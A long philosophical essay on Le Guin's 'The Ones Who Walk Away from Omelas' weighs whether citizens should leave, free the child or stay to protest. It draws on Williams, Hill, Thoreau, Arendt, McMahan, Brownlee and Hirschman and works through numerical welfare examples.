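A few citizens never accept the terms and walk out of Omelas. In the worked example, a woman who moves to an ordinary town falls from 80 to 50. She also loses her home, her friends and possibly her family, while the child stays at −1,000 and never learns that she has gone. A utilitarian would call this a waste, since one person is worse off and nobody is better off. Her leaving should also puzzle people who think the citizens wrong the child, because the rest of the city goes on wronging it. Wielenberg's creator, unlike the woman, prevents a ruined life by declining to make a world that contains one.

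If she is right to leave, it must be for some reason other than the good that leaving does. The best-known proposals come from writers concerned with weapons research, American slavery and Nazi Germany, few of whom had emigration in mind.

### What each person does

Williams argues in *Against Utilitarianism* that people bear a special responsibility for their own actions, and that utilitarianism has no room for this idea. One of his examples is George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the older man tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone keener, who will probably push the research along faster. A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept, because his family would gain and the research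 would go more slowly. Williams thinks this ignores George's integrity, by which he means acting from the commitments that are most deeply one's own.

The dispute is partly about what Williams called negative responsibility. According to *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), ethics course notes from Pomona College, his complaint is that utilitarians hold us responsible for too much, including what other people do.

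A keeper in Omelas could be in George's position, hating the work and kicking the child as gently as he can. If he resigns, a rougher man may take over. Integrity gives him a reason to resign anyway, even if the child would suffer more. Williams did not claim that integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to release nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian answer, that Jim should shoot, was probably right.

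Most citizens are not keepers, and a keeper could resign and go on living in the city. Integrity therefore explains leaving only if ordinary life in Omelas makes people do things they reject. To some extent it does, because a mother who stays must explain the terms to her daughter, or let someone else do so, and then hope that the girl obeys them.

Integrity also helps explain why those who leave do not free the child first. If people are responsible mainly for what they do themselves, a rescuer who ruins the harvest is responsible for the ruin. A citizen who cannot bear either to live by the terms or to destroy the city can avoid both only by leaving. But a keeper who sincerely believes in the terms could also appeal to integrity, since he acts on his deepest commitments when he locks the door. To show that the woman who leaves is right and he is wrong, we still need the argument that the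 citizens wrong the child.

### Refusing to be associated with a wrong

Thomas Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, asks why anyone should denounce a serious injustice when the people responsible will not listen and the protester may suffer for it. Some people say that "one cannot stand silently by", while others suspect the protester of a self-righteous wish to be, or appear, morally pure. Hill answers that speaking out can be a way to dissociate oneself from a wrong, which may be worth doing even when it changes nothing.

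The idea is familiar from smaller groups. Suppose a choir votes to expel a woman because of her religion. A tenor who voted against this may resign, even though he knows that the choir can easily replace him and will not take her back. Although he did not expel her, he would still belong to the group that did if he kept singing with it. Citizens who merely know about the child are in much the same position, so dissociation gives them a reason to leave even if integrity does not.

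The tenor would probably tell the choir why he was going, and much of the point of a futile gesture seems to be what it expresses. Flanigan (2023) discusses victims who fight back against an attacker they have no hope of stopping. The usual explanation is that they are defending their honour or dignity. Flanigan replies that this is not really defence, and that fighting back is justified as protest because it expresses their rejection of the wrong. LSE's *What's the Point of Protest* (2023) considers the 2003 London march against the invasion of Iraq, which 1.5 million people joined but which did not keep Britain out of the war. In it, Jonathan Parry and a friend agree that such a protest can be worthwhile but disagree about why. In each of these cases, somebody sees or hears the gesture. The people who leave Omelas go alone and, as far as we know, say nothing, so their neighbours may not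 realise that they have rejected anything.

### Thoreau and Arendt

Thoreau wrote *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience* (1849) in response to American slavery and the war against Mexico. He thought each person had a duty to "wash his hands of" a wrong and stop giving it practical support, but no duty to devote his life to ending it, even if it was enormous. Some of his neighbours boasted that they would refuse to march to Mexico, yet their money paid for someone else to go. He wrote that a person who wants to pursue other things must first make sure that he is not "sitting upon another man's shoulders".

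Those who leave Omelas seem to be following this advice, but Thoreau wants the rider to get off so that the man underneath can pursue his own interests, and when one citizen leaves, the child still suffers for all the others. Elsewhere in the essay, Thoreau says that someone who has wrongly taken a plank from a drowning man must give it back even if he himself then drowns, and that Americans must stop holding slaves even if they cease to exist as a people. By that stricter standard, the citizens should free the child whatever happens to Omelas.

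Thoreau also stayed in Massachusetts, where he refused to pay a tax and spent a night in jail in 1846. He predicted that slavery in America would end if even one honest man gave up slaveholding, withdrew from his partnership with the state and went to jail for it. Slavery lasted almost twenty years after Thoreau's night in jail and ended only after a civil war.

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who fled Germany in 1933, asks what was different about the few people who refused to take any part in public life under the Nazis. She argues that they asked themselves whether they could live in peace with themselves after doing certain things. They refused to murder because they did not want to live with themselves as murderers, and they did not expect their refusal to improve the world. Arendt does not think they had better principles,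 since respectable people with firm principles were the first to give in, exchanging one set of values for another.

After the war, officials who had kept their jobs accused these people of thinking only of their own souls, and said that they themselves had stayed to prevent something worse. Arendt answers that people who choose a lesser evil quickly forget that they chose evil, and that the Nazis exploited this. Officials accepted each new measure against the Jews because they thought refusing to cooperate would make things worse. She answers the charge of irresponsibility by arguing that nobody can take responsibility for the world without at least a little political power, so complete powerlessness is a valid excuse.

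Helplessness is a much weaker excuse in Omelas. The narrator says that the young visitors come to accept their "helplessness", but any of them could end the arrangement by saying something kind to the child. They are helpless only in the sense that they think the city would lose too much. Whether their inaction is justified therefore depends on whether they are right about that loss.

Arendt adds that refusing support could be a powerful weapon if enough people did it. Each person who leaves Omelas also reduces the number who would lose by a rescue. In the worked example, even a utilitarian would free the child once 99,966 people had left and only 33 citizens remained. By then, those who left would have given up almost three million points in total, about as many as the citizens would have lost if the child had been rescued at the start.

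### The charge of self-indulgence

Many people suspect that those who leave care more about their own purity than about the child. Williams (1976), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, examines this kind of accusation, which people often make against someone who refuses to do a terrible thing when refusing will lead to something worse. He argues that the accusation is about the person's motive. A self-indulgent man thinks about his own generosity, and enjoys having expressed it, instead of thinking about what somebody needs. Williams compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. A utilitarian can have the same fault if, for example, he abandons a person who depends on him because he likes to see himself as a servant of the general good.

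If Williams is right, showing that someone's departure helped nobody does not prove that she was self-indulgent. She may think that others will do this evil but that it will not come about through her. Williams says that this thought is not itself a motive. The motive behind it may be fear of pollution, a kind of pride, or horror at what is happening to the child. Le Guin does not tell us what those who leave are thinking. They go quietly and give up a great deal, and Williams observes that such sacrifice leaves less room for admiring one's own virtue, though it does leave some.

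People who leave might also be looking for relief. Kanski, in *Leaving Omelas*, borrows a distinction from Stefan Zweig's novel *Beware of Pity* between pity that leads someone to stand by the sufferer to the end and pity that is only impatience to be rid of a painful feeling. Kanski suspects that his own donations and second-hand clothes often come from the second kind. Someone who runs away from Omelas because she can't stand thinking about the cellar may be doing something similar. But she could probably get relief more easily by staying, since most of the young people who stay feel better in the end.

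A citizen's motives for leaving matter less than the accusation of vanity implies. If she ought to have freed the child, good reasons for leaving don't change that. If leaving was right, doing it partly out of vanity would be a flaw in her character but would not make it wrong.

### Whether leaving ends complicity

Mattias Caro, who teaches the story to high school students, writes in Ethika Politika that those who leave are "defeated". He thinks they are still part of Omelas because they have left the child to its fate.

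Leaving ends some of a citizen's connections with the wrong. She no longer works for the city or enjoys its good weather, and her neighbours can no longer take her cheerfulness at the festival as a sign that the terms are acceptable. But she is still responsible for what she did before she left. She is also responsible for not helping when she could have, as a lifeguard would be if he resigned in protest against the pool's owners while a swimmer was calling to him.

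Leaving affects whether someone takes part in the wrong and benefits from it, but it makes almost no difference to whether she should have stopped it. A defender of those who leave could reply that the lifeguard can save the swimmer without hurting anyone, while rescuing the child would ruin a city. But if that ruin excuses someone who walks away without helping, it also excuses a citizen who stays.

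Leaving may even make the child's position worse. The people who leave are those who object most to the child's suffering, so each departure leaves behind a population slightly more accepting of it. Arendt thought doubters and sceptics were more reliable under a criminal regime than people who hold fast to accepted standards, and doubters are probably the people Omelas loses. If they had all stayed, there might now be enough of them to start a public debate about the child.

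One defence of those who leave Omelas is that people who stay seem to stop objecting. A girl of fifteen who plans to change the city from within may well be defending it by the time she is thirty. If she leaves, she is more likely to keep objecting, though doing so from outside the city does little to help the child. The criticism of leaving is stronger against older people, because they have shown that someone can spend decades in Omelas and still reject it.

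On Arendt's view, the youngest of those who leave would have no reason to feel guilty about the health and education they take with them. She thought it as wrong to feel guilty without having done anything as to feel innocent when one is guilty. They may still owe the child something because they benefited from its suffering. They also know about the child in the cellar, and that knowledge may be rare enough outside the city to be useful.

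### Whether there is anywhere innocent to go

*One Does Not Simply Walk Away from Omelas*, a 2025 forum post, claims that the only way out of Omelas is to die. Part of its argument is that real people could not bear to think of themselves as doing evil, so they would learn to hate the child and enjoy tormenting it. Anyone who tried to leave would threaten this pretence, and the others would kill them in public as a warning.

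People sometimes think less of victims they cannot help, but the experiments on this found mild disapproval and nothing like a wish to torture anyone. The prediction also describes a nastier, though perhaps more realistic, place than Le Guin's city, where nobody guards the gates and many citizens weep over the child.

The rest of the argument is that leaving is pointless because every society faces the same incentives and trade-offs. Firenze similarly complains that those who leave have no better society to join. Le Guin came close to agreeing when she told the critic Carl Freedman in 2006 that "all privileged lives are based on injustice", as quoted in *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" Defies Genre* (2017).

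Even if that is true, it does not follow that all places are equally bad. If a nurse leaves a hospital where the doctors beat their patients, her leaving is not pointless just because the next hospital is short of beds. Some injustice may be unavoidable wherever she works, but she no longer has to depend on the beatings. The argument would count against someone who left Omelas expecting never to benefit from injustice again, but not against someone who only wanted to live where people are allowed to comfort a suffering child.

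### Duty, permission and silence

Bassford thinks conscience forbids anyone who knows the terms to stay, and compares those who leave with people who refuse to serve in an unjust war. But a conscientious objector refuses one kind of service and may be able to go home to his children afterwards. Thoreau and Arendt also regard withdrawal as the least we should expect of people. Arendt says that it is not everybody's business to be a saint or a hero, but that moral responsibility is everybody's business. Both ask people to stop supporting a wrong, which a keeper can do by resigning and a dancer by staying away from the festival. A duty to leave home for good is far more demanding, and a parent of small children may have a duty not to leave them.

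For citizens without such ties, leaving seems permissible unless they ought to free the child instead. It is harder to say whether leaving is admirable. We admire someone who runs into a burning house to save a stranger because she does more good than duty requires. Leaving Omelas can require great sacrifice, but it saves nobody. We can still admire what it shows about a person, as we might admire an heir who gives up a fortune on learning that it came from a swindle, even though he cannot trace the victims. But we would admire him less if he knew where a victim was and did not help, and the citizens who leave Omelas know where the child is.

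Leaving would do more good if people explained why they were going. The citizens already know about the child, but they may not know that a neighbour they respect finds the terms intolerable, and some may secretly agree. People in other towns could learn even more, since those who come by train for the festival may never have heard of the cellar. Some might stop coming if they knew. Explaining would not break the terms, because telling other people about the child is not a kindness to it.

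A woman who leaves Omelas should say why she is going, unless she has a good reason to keep quiet, such as protecting the family she leaves behind. People may more readily suspect her of showing off if she explains herself, but keeping quiet to avoid looking self-righteous would put her own image ahead of a small chance of helping the child, which is very close to the fault Williams describes.

### The mountains and the revolution

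Le Guin gives a few clues about where these people are going. The narrator imagines festival visitors coming by train from towns up and down the coast, but those who leave walk west or north, towards the mountains that half encircle the city. This would be a strange route if they only wanted to live in an ordinary town. Each of them travels alone, yet the narrator speaks of "the place they go towards" as a single place, so they may meet there. The forum post describes them as idealists looking for a happy society with no victim, and Joy reads the ending in roughly the same way. Such a destination would explain why the narrator finds the place harder to imagine than Omelas.

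Le Guin suggested another possibility at the end of her note to *The Day Before the Revolution*, where she wrote that the story is "about one of the ones who walked away from Omelas". Library of America's *From Ursula K. Le Guin* (2017) records that the story came out three months after her novel *The Dispossessed* and won the Nebula Award, a major science fiction prize.

Le Guin's *The Day Before the Revolution* (1974) follows an old woman, Laia Asieo Odo, through what seems to be the last day of her life. Odo founded the anarchist movement whose followers, several generations later, are the people of *The Dispossessed*. She was born in a dirty city on a dirty river, where she stole fruit as a child, and has never lived in Omelas. At twenty-two she went to the capital to start a revolution. She spent fifteen years in prison, where she wrote her most important book after soldiers or police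 killed her husband in an uprising. Now seventy-two and weakened by a stroke, she reflects that "escape had never been her game". Later that day she slips out of the cooperative house where she lives, walks through a slum market and has to rest on a doorstep. She feels that the people around her are her own, and that "she had never left home".

If Odo walked away from Omelas, then walking away can mean refusing to live by a society's terms while staying to fight them. Many of the objections to leaving would not apply to her, because she does not abandon the people at the bottom of her society, deprive it of a critic, or stay silent. But in the earlier story, those who leave go out through the gates and do not come back, and a later note cannot change that. Odo is better evidence of what Le Guin admired than of what happens after people leave Omelas.

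Odo believes there will always be misery, waste and cruelty, and she has never promised to change that. She wants to abolish misery that serves as "the source of profit and the means of power for other people". That kind of misery distinguishes Omelas from a decent town with ordinary troubles, so those who leave have something possible to look for. Creating such a place would involve suffering and violence. Fourteen hundred people died with Odo's husband, and Odo herself once planted mines in a shipyard.

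If those who leave met beyond the mountains and built a town, they would show that people can live well without a child in a cellar, though the citizens may already know this from their neighbours on the coast. The town would help the child more if it could take in people from Omelas after a rescue, though someone would still have to go back to free the child. In the worked example, a refuge where life was worth 70 would cut each citizen's loss from 30 points to 10. Those losses would still total almost a million points, so a utilitarian would still keep the child locked up. But for anyone who thinks that only disastrous losses could justify the cellar, a town with spare grain and good doctors might remove the justification, provided that the terms of the bargain did not extend to the town.

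## Freeing the child

Those who leave Omelas could have freed the child first. That would end the child's misery, but if the terms are real, it would also end the city's special happiness, so the other citizens might accuse the rescuer of harming thousands of people. Whether the accusation is fair depends on exactly what the rescuer does to them and whether they had any right to what they lose.

### Whether the rescuer harms the city

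Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, imagines a mountain rescue worker driving two badly injured men to hospital. If he drives past a third man, Charlie, who is trapped in the path of a rolling boulder, he allows Charlie to die. If instead the boulder is blocking the road and he pushes it onto Charlie to get through, he kills Charlie. Woollard thinks the worker may drive past Charlie to save the other two, but may not push the boulder onto him.

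Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person is involved in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she identified four kinds of involvement. In the case of a fire, a person does harm by lighting it or by feeding it when it would have gone out, and allows harm by walking past with an extinguisher or by opening a steel door that was holding back the flames. On this account, the keepers do harm because they keep the child's misery going, and a silent visitor allows it. A rescuer allows whatever harm follows, because she removes something that has been protecting the city.

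McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), thinks that removing protection is sometimes worse than allowing harm. Suppose a man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net. An enemy who pulls the net away kills him. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch several other people, she merely allows him to die. On McMahan's view, people who withdraw protection merely allow harm only if they provided the protection themselves and it either needs more from them or has not yet begun to work.

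By McMahan's test, a rescuer who frees the child only allows Omelas to lose its protection. She did not provide that protection, just as the enemy did not provide the net, but she is acting for the child, who did. The child protects the city only while it suffers, and if it slipped out through an unlocked door, it would stop providing something it had never agreed to provide. McMahan accepts that one person can act on behalf of another, and the child is begging someone to let it out, so a rescuer who does so withdraws the child's help on the child's behalf.

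It also matters who owns the protection. Woollard thinks that a man may move his own net to save his wife, even though a stranger will then hit the ground, but that he may not take the stranger's net. If people in a burning building had chained a child to one corner of a net to hold it up, somebody who unchained the child would take nothing that belonged to those people.

This defence works only if the citizens fall back to what they would have had without the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a man standing on a gallows with a noose round his neck. Pulling the lever removes the floor that was holding him up, but it is plainly killing because, as Samuel Rickless explains, no threat existed until the lever moved. If the punishment for freeing the child is a plague that would never otherwise have come, opening the cellar is more like pulling the lever. Le Guin's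 word "wither" suggests the loss of something that the child's misery was keeping alive, but it does not rule out a punishment.

Foot and Quinn connect the distinction with rights. They think our rights against interference are generally stronger than our rights to help. The child's right not to be locked up is of the stronger kind, while the citizens could claim at most a right to the child's help. Quinn adds that if other people could rightly injure a man whenever they had more to gain than he had to lose, his body would not really be his but would "belong to the human community", which fairly describes the child's position in Omelas.

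Some philosophers reject the distinction between killing and letting die. Rachels argues in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. If he is right, having only allowed a harm is no excuse, either for a rescuer who lets the harvests fail or for the silent visitors who leave the child where it is.

### Whether the citizens have acquired a claim

People in Omelas marry, plant vineyards and have children in the belief that the good weather will last. Even if they had no right to it at first, they might say they have one now. In *Getting Rights out of Wrongs*, Brownlee (2020) argues that wrongdoing can create new rights. A community has no right to build a school in breach of planning regulations, but once a sound school is built, the people who use it have a right to keep it, especially if demolition would waste public money or leave them without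 a school. A student has no right to a university place he gets because the university discriminates against better-qualified applicants, but he may gain one if the discrimination comes to light only in his final year. Brownlee even thinks that a woman who kidnaps a girl and raises her well for many years can acquire a right to remain her parent, especially if the girl wants this and it is good for her.

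Brownlee explains these rights partly by the work and skill people have invested, and partly by the fact that legitimate expectations can grow out of illegitimate ones. A farmer who has tended the same vines for thirty years could appeal to both. But his good weather requires somebody to hurt the child again tomorrow, whereas the school can stay open without hurting anyone, and the kidnapped girl wants to stay. Pupils would have no right to keep a school open if that required keeping a child chained in its basement.

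Philosophers who write about legitimate expectations also usually require that the system that created the expectations be just, or at least not grossly unjust. Omelas is grossly unjust, but some of its people have relied on its terms innocently. A seven-year-old boy who has never had a fever and has never heard of the child could fairly ask for medicine and food when his good health ends. His claim is against the adults who raised him to depend on the child's suffering, and it does not give him or them a right to have that suffering continue.

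### An ordinary town or a famine

As Fenton-Hathaway (2017) observes, Le Guin's narrator says clearly that freeing the child would destroy the city's prosperity, but the story leaves open how much would remain. In a milder outcome, Omelas becomes an ordinary town, and each citizen's welfare falls from 80 to 50. In a harsher one, crops fail and disease spreads. The Japanese story *Dororo*, which *The Ones Who Can't Walk Away* (2021) compares with Omelas, ends similarly, when a peace secured by sacrificing a son gives way to drought, landslides and war.

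To compare the two versions, suppose the famine kills 1,000 children, each of whom falls to −500 from suffering, and everyone else falls to 20. The rescued child rises from −1,000 to 5 in both versions.

| View | Ordinary town | Famine |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Keep the child confined, by about 3 million points | Keep the child confined, by about 6.5 million points |
| Priority to the worst-off person | Release | Release, because −500 is better than −1,000 |
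| Extra weight for the worse off, k = 50 | Release | Release |
| Extra weight for the worse off, k = 200 | Keep the child confined | Keep the child confined |
| Limited aggregation | Release, if a loss of 30 is too small to count | Keep the child confined |
| Comparing people one at a time | Release | Release |
| Absolute rule against using people | Release | Release |
| Threshold deontology | Release | Perhaps keep the child confined |

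Utilitarians oppose the rescue in both versions, though by a larger margin in the famine. Only limited aggregationists and threshold deontologists judge the two versions differently. Limited aggregationists can disregard 99,999 small losses but not the deaths of 1,000 children, and threshold deontologists may decide that a famine is bad enough to override the child's right.

Some of the views that still favour release in the famine case are hard to accept. With k = 50, the extra weight for the child's misery keeps release the better outcome until about 22,000 children starve. People who compare losses one at a time would favour release even beyond that number, because no starving child loses as much as the child in the cellar gains. An absolutist can say that the keepers must stop using the child whatever happens, but this does not imply that a passer-by must open the door and bring on the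 famine.

Whether freeing the child is justified may depend on why the famine would come. If the valley is too poor to feed so many people and only the child's misery makes it fertile, the rescuer withdraws help that the city should never have taken. If the famine is a punishment for breaking the terms, she sets it off, although whoever made the terms presumably shares the blame. The first kind of rescue seems easier to justify, but the same number of children die. McMahan himself doubted that the distinction could matter so much. In a passage quoted on the web page *doing and allowing*, he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than all the extra life that would be lost.

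A citizen who expects Omelas to become an ordinary town can therefore free the child with a fairly clear conscience, but one who expects a famine should hesitate and prepare. For example, she could store grain and find doctors in another town, which the terms do not forbid. If the famine is only a return to natural scarcity, enough preparation could bring the outcome much closer to that of an ordinary town. A citizen who uses the danger of famine as a reason to wait, but does nothing to reduce it, is probably just accepting the terms.

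### Too damaged to free

The citizens believe the child is too damaged to enjoy freedom, which gives them a reason not to rescue it even if the city would be unharmed. Le Guin's narrator accordingly calls the rescue a "single, small improvement", but ending the child's misery would be a large improvement even if the child never knew joy.

A deeper problem is that the citizens have helped cause the damage they cite. By their reasoning, a healthy child entering the cellar would have a strong claim to be let out, because it would have a great deal to gain from freedom. After a few years of hunger and kicks, it would have less to gain and so a weaker claim. Treating the child worse would therefore give the citizens a better excuse for keeping it there. But people who deny someone a decent life cannot use the resulting damage as a reason to go on denying it.

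One of Brownlee's examples seems to count against this. Sameer steals the first dose of a scarce medicine that other patients need too. He had no right to take it, but once he has started the course, stopping would give him a slow and painful death, and nobody else can use the remaining doses. Brownlee thinks he now has a right to continue. The results of a wrong justify continuing it in this case, but that is because stopping would no longer help the other patients, whereas freeing the child in the cellar could still help the child, who asks to be freed.

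The damage may still matter to someone who did not cause it. A visiting doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients might give it to the one more likely to recover, even if the other was frail from years of abuse. She would be deciding how to do the most good with the medicine, without making either patient ill. The keepers are making the child ill, so they cannot use her reasoning to excuse continuing.

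If the citizens are right that the child would be wretched without walls and darkness, that is a reason to free it gently, but not to starve it. A rescuer could take it to a small, dim room, clean its sores, and leave the door open so that it could come out when it was ready.

### Letting guilt within the walls

The narrator's other objection is that giving up thousands of people's happiness for one child would "let guilt within the walls". This might mean that the rescuer would be guilty of a serious wrong, but that assumes what the citizens need to show, and they have not shown it in the milder version. They would have a better case in the famine, because the rescuer would have to answer for the deaths of children who had done nothing to the child in the cellar. Even if she was right to open the door, she should feel something like the regret that Williams thought the lorry driver would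 feel.

The phrase might instead mean that the citizens would start to feel guilty. Perhaps they could live at peace with the child's confinement only as long as nobody challenged it, and seeing the child in the sunlight would make them ashamed. But if they have been wronging the child all along, they are already guilty, and the rescue would only make them notice, just as an audit reveals a dishonest bank's debts without creating them.

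### Acting without asking

A citizen who ends the arrangement on her own is better justified by the child's claim than by her duties as a beneficiary. Somebody who hears a prisoner crying in a neighbour's cellar does not have to ask the rest of the street before letting the prisoner out, even if they have all voted to keep the door locked. Brownlee mentions that third parties have a right to intervene, which they can assert only once somebody does wrong. The citizens have been doing wrong for years, so anyone who reaches the child's door can already assert that right.

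The citizens could object that the street's welfare does not depend on the neighbour's prisoner. A rescuer in Omelas changes the lives of 99,999 people, including babies, and nobody chose her to do that. This objection is serious, and in other cases it might be decisive. One person should not drain a lake that a town depends on just because she is sure the town would be better off without it. But each visitor who leaves the child there is also deciding for somebody else, since the child has had less say than anyone.

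A rescuer may also be wrong about what will follow, and Omelas has many possible rescuers. If 5,000 living citizens have visited the child, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that a rescue would be harmless, the chance that at least one reached that conclusion is more than 99 per cent. Since one person can end the arrangement, the decision tends to fall to whoever worries least about the consequences. That is a good reason to consult other people about the facts, such as how much food the city has and whether its neighbours would help, but it does not give those people a veto over the child's release.

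So in the milder version, one citizen may open the door without anyone's permission. A keeper seems to have a duty to open it, because he can stop imprisoning the child only by letting it out. (If he merely stopped bringing food, the child would starve.) Other citizens would be giving up a benefit they had no right to in order to help someone in terrible need, and it is hard to see what would excuse them from helping. In the famine version the duty is much less clear. Few people would blame a mother who could not bring herself to open the door if she knew that her own daughter would die, though this would not entitle her to lock it. A citizen who expected a famine should at least warn the others and let them prepare before opening the door.

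### Killing the child instead

In Isabel J. Kim's short story *Why Don't We Just Kill the Kid in the Omelas Hole* (2024), opponents of the arrangement murder the child to attack it. *Three variations on Omelas* quotes a passage in which the lights go out, the pipes burst and a typhoon approaches, so the people in charge put another child in the hole. The opponents kill that child too. They display the third dead child in clothes that any other child in Omelas might wear, to remind the citizens that it was one of their own.

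The city eventually catches the killer of the fourth child. He explains his reasons in an interrogation that readers quote in *Maybe the kid in the hole was always a bad idea*, a 2024 discussion on the website MetaFilter. He thinks the city will stop putting children in the hole if the rebels kill enough of the children. When the executioner tells him many other people died as a result, he apologises and seems to mean it. He admits that killing felt bad, but says "it's better than being locked in the hole for your entire life".

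That last remark is his best defence, since death might be better for a child than decades in the hole. But a rebel who can reach the child to kill it might be able to carry it out instead, and Le Guin's child begs for freedom, not death. His other reason is worse. He kills the child to frighten everyone into changing, which uses it much as the keepers do when they make it suffer for everyone's happiness. The child's claim gives others a reason to end the arrangement, for which the child alone in Omelas bears no responsibility. Killing the child ends that claim without satisfying it and leads the city to choose another victim, so that after four murders the city has used five children instead of one.

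Joy argues in Typebar Magazine that Kim misreads Le Guin's story as claiming that happiness requires suffering. Joy also objects that Kim's rebels inflict great pain on others in pursuit of a happier society. The rebels do this, but Kim may well intend readers to notice it, since the executioner asks the killer how it felt.

Someone who carried the child to safety might condemn another child to the cellar. Le Guin does not say whether Omelas could recover by locking up a second child, but in Kim's version it can. The rescuer would still have saved the child who was begging her for help, and the people who chose another would be responsible for doing so. But she could not end the arrangement alone, because enough other citizens would have to refuse to put a new child in the cellar, even while the harvest was failing.

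## Staying to protest and change the terms

A rescuer would have to change her neighbours' minds to keep the city from putting another child in the cellar. She could stay in Omelas to do this, since it would be hard to persuade them after leaving. If she expected that freeing the child would only make Omelas an ordinary town, and that no other child would be put in the cellar, protesting would be worse than freeing the child immediately, because the child would suffer throughout the campaign. But if she feared that freeing the child would lead to a famine or a replacement, persuading the others might be the only way to end the arrangement permanently without a disaster.

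### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit and Voice* (2018), the economist Albert O. Hirschman distinguishes two ways members can respond when an organisation goes wrong. They can use exit, which means withdrawing, as customers do when they change shops, or voice, which means trying to put things right by complaining, arguing or proposing something better. When members leave, the people in charge learn that something is wrong but little about what it is. They learn more when members speak up, but speaking up takes effort, may bring reprisals, and often works only if many people do it together.

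People who leave often weaken the voice of those who stay. When a public school begins to decline, the parents best able to press for reform may move their children to private schools. Some governments have exploited this effect. Hirschman mentions Castro's Cuba, which got rid of critics through emigration. HuffPost's *The Largest Human Rights Movement in the East* describes Roland Jahn, whom East Germany sentenced to 22 months in prison in 1982 for displaying the flag of the Polish trade union Solidarity, then forced out to West Germany a year later. Omelas does not need to expel its critics, because they leave voluntarily.

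Members who are loyal in Hirschman's sense hesitate to leave an organisation at the first sign of decline and, unless their loyalty is blind, try hard to save it once things get bad enough. A loyal citizen of Omelas would try to change the city's terms out of love for it, rather than defend them.

Leaving can also strengthen protest. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) describes how mass flight to West Germany and growing demonstrations at home together brought down the East German regime in 1989. Some protesters used the slogan "we're staying here", meaning in part that they were staying to change things. Activists in Leipzig told Hirschman that it also meant "we're staying although we don't like it", or "you won't get rid of us".

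The East Germans left quickly, publicly and in large numbers, whereas people leave Omelas silently and one at a time. A government also needs workers and taxpayers, but the terms of Omelas do not seem to require any particular number of citizens. So departures from Omelas probably weaken protest more than they help it.

In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa argues that people have power when leaving is easy, because they can go elsewhere, and also when it is so hard that they have to fight together. They have less power between these extremes. Omelas seems to fall there, because its gates are open but people who leave lose their homes and friends. A few of the strongest critics leave anyway, and the others are too comfortable to organise.

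Hirschman was among the young Jews who emigrated from Germany after Hitler took power. Heins (2020) quotes his suspicion that his interest in exit and voice came from "a carefully repressed sense of guilt" about the weakened Jewish community left behind. Hirschman thought this guilt was intellectually absurd, because by then nobody could have protested effectively, whether they stayed or left. Citizens who leave Omelas do not have that excuse, since they have little to fear from speaking up in a city without soldiers or secret police.

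### What protest could consist of

Sean Vivier's short story *The Ones Who Don't Walk Away*, which Kurt Schiller discusses in *Omelas, Je T'Aime*, lists several ways to oppose the arrangement. Citizens could argue with their neighbours, write essays, run for office, attempt a rescue or offer to take the child's place. Vivier's narrator instead visits the child, plays with her and holds her when she cries. Under Le Guin's terms, the narrator's first kind word would end the city's happiness, so the narrator would be carrying out a rescue without realising it. Citizens could write essays and hold meetings without breaking those terms.

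Omelas has no king to petition, so protesters would mostly have to talk to one another. Hirschman calls this horizontal voice, and he calls appeals to the authorities vertical voice. Suppose 30,000 of the 99,999 citizens privately find the terms intolerable, but each believes that hardly anyone agrees. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they accept the terms. A secret ballot could show each of them in one afternoon that 29,999 others agree.

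A vote could not take away the child's claim to be free. But if most citizens voted to give up their special happiness, they could also promise not to lock up anyone else, set a date for freeing the child, and fill the granaries before then. Those who lost the vote would have a weaker complaint than if a stranger had secretly freed the child, though the city's babies would still have had no say.

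People sometimes value protest for its own sake, which can lead citizens to join a campaign even though they would share in the result if they left the work to others. A citizen who has been ashamed of her silence for years, for example, may find it a relief to speak. Hirschman at first treated protest only as a burden on the person doing it. In later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he says that the protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 reminded him that this is not always true.

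Offering a willing substitute is less promising. The terms require misery, and a volunteer who knew that the whole city admired her might not be miserable enough. Vivier jokes about a masochist who volunteers because he would enjoy it, but he would not meet the terms because he would not be miserable. Nobody could safely test a substitute either, since letting the child out to make room would break the terms.

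But the offer could work as protest even if the city turned it down. A citizen who stood up at the festival and offered to take the child's place would make her neighbours think about what they were asking of the child. Some might reply that the arrangement is right but that they are not willing to suffer for it themselves. Their position is consistent, because people can think a sacrifice would do more good than harm without thinking that they must make it. But it would be awkward for them to defend that position while forcing the sacrifice on a child.

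### Whether the terms are fixed

The citizens could also investigate whether the terms are true. The Nation's *The Worldmaking of N.K. Jemisin* describes them as believing that the child's suffering is necessary, which leaves open whether they are right. They learned this as children from adults who also benefited from the suffering. If nobody has ever freed a child in Omelas, the citizens have not seen whether doing so would make the city wither.

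Citizens could do much of this research without contacting the child. Farmers could compare harvests on either side of the city's boundary. Historians could look for records from before the first child was imprisoned. If Holbo is right that one child follows another, there may have been a few days between one child's death and the next one's imprisonment, and diaries from those days might mention whether the weather changed or people fell ill.

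In the worked example, the citizens lose 2,999,970 points from a rescue if the terms are true and nothing if they are false, while the child gains 1,005 either way. A utilitarian should therefore free the child only if the chance that the terms are true is below about 1 in 3,000. Even good evidence against the terms might not bring the chance that low. But looking through old diaries for evidence takes almost no effort, so even citizens who want to keep the child in the cellar have no good reason to oppose it, unless they would rather not know whether the terms are true.

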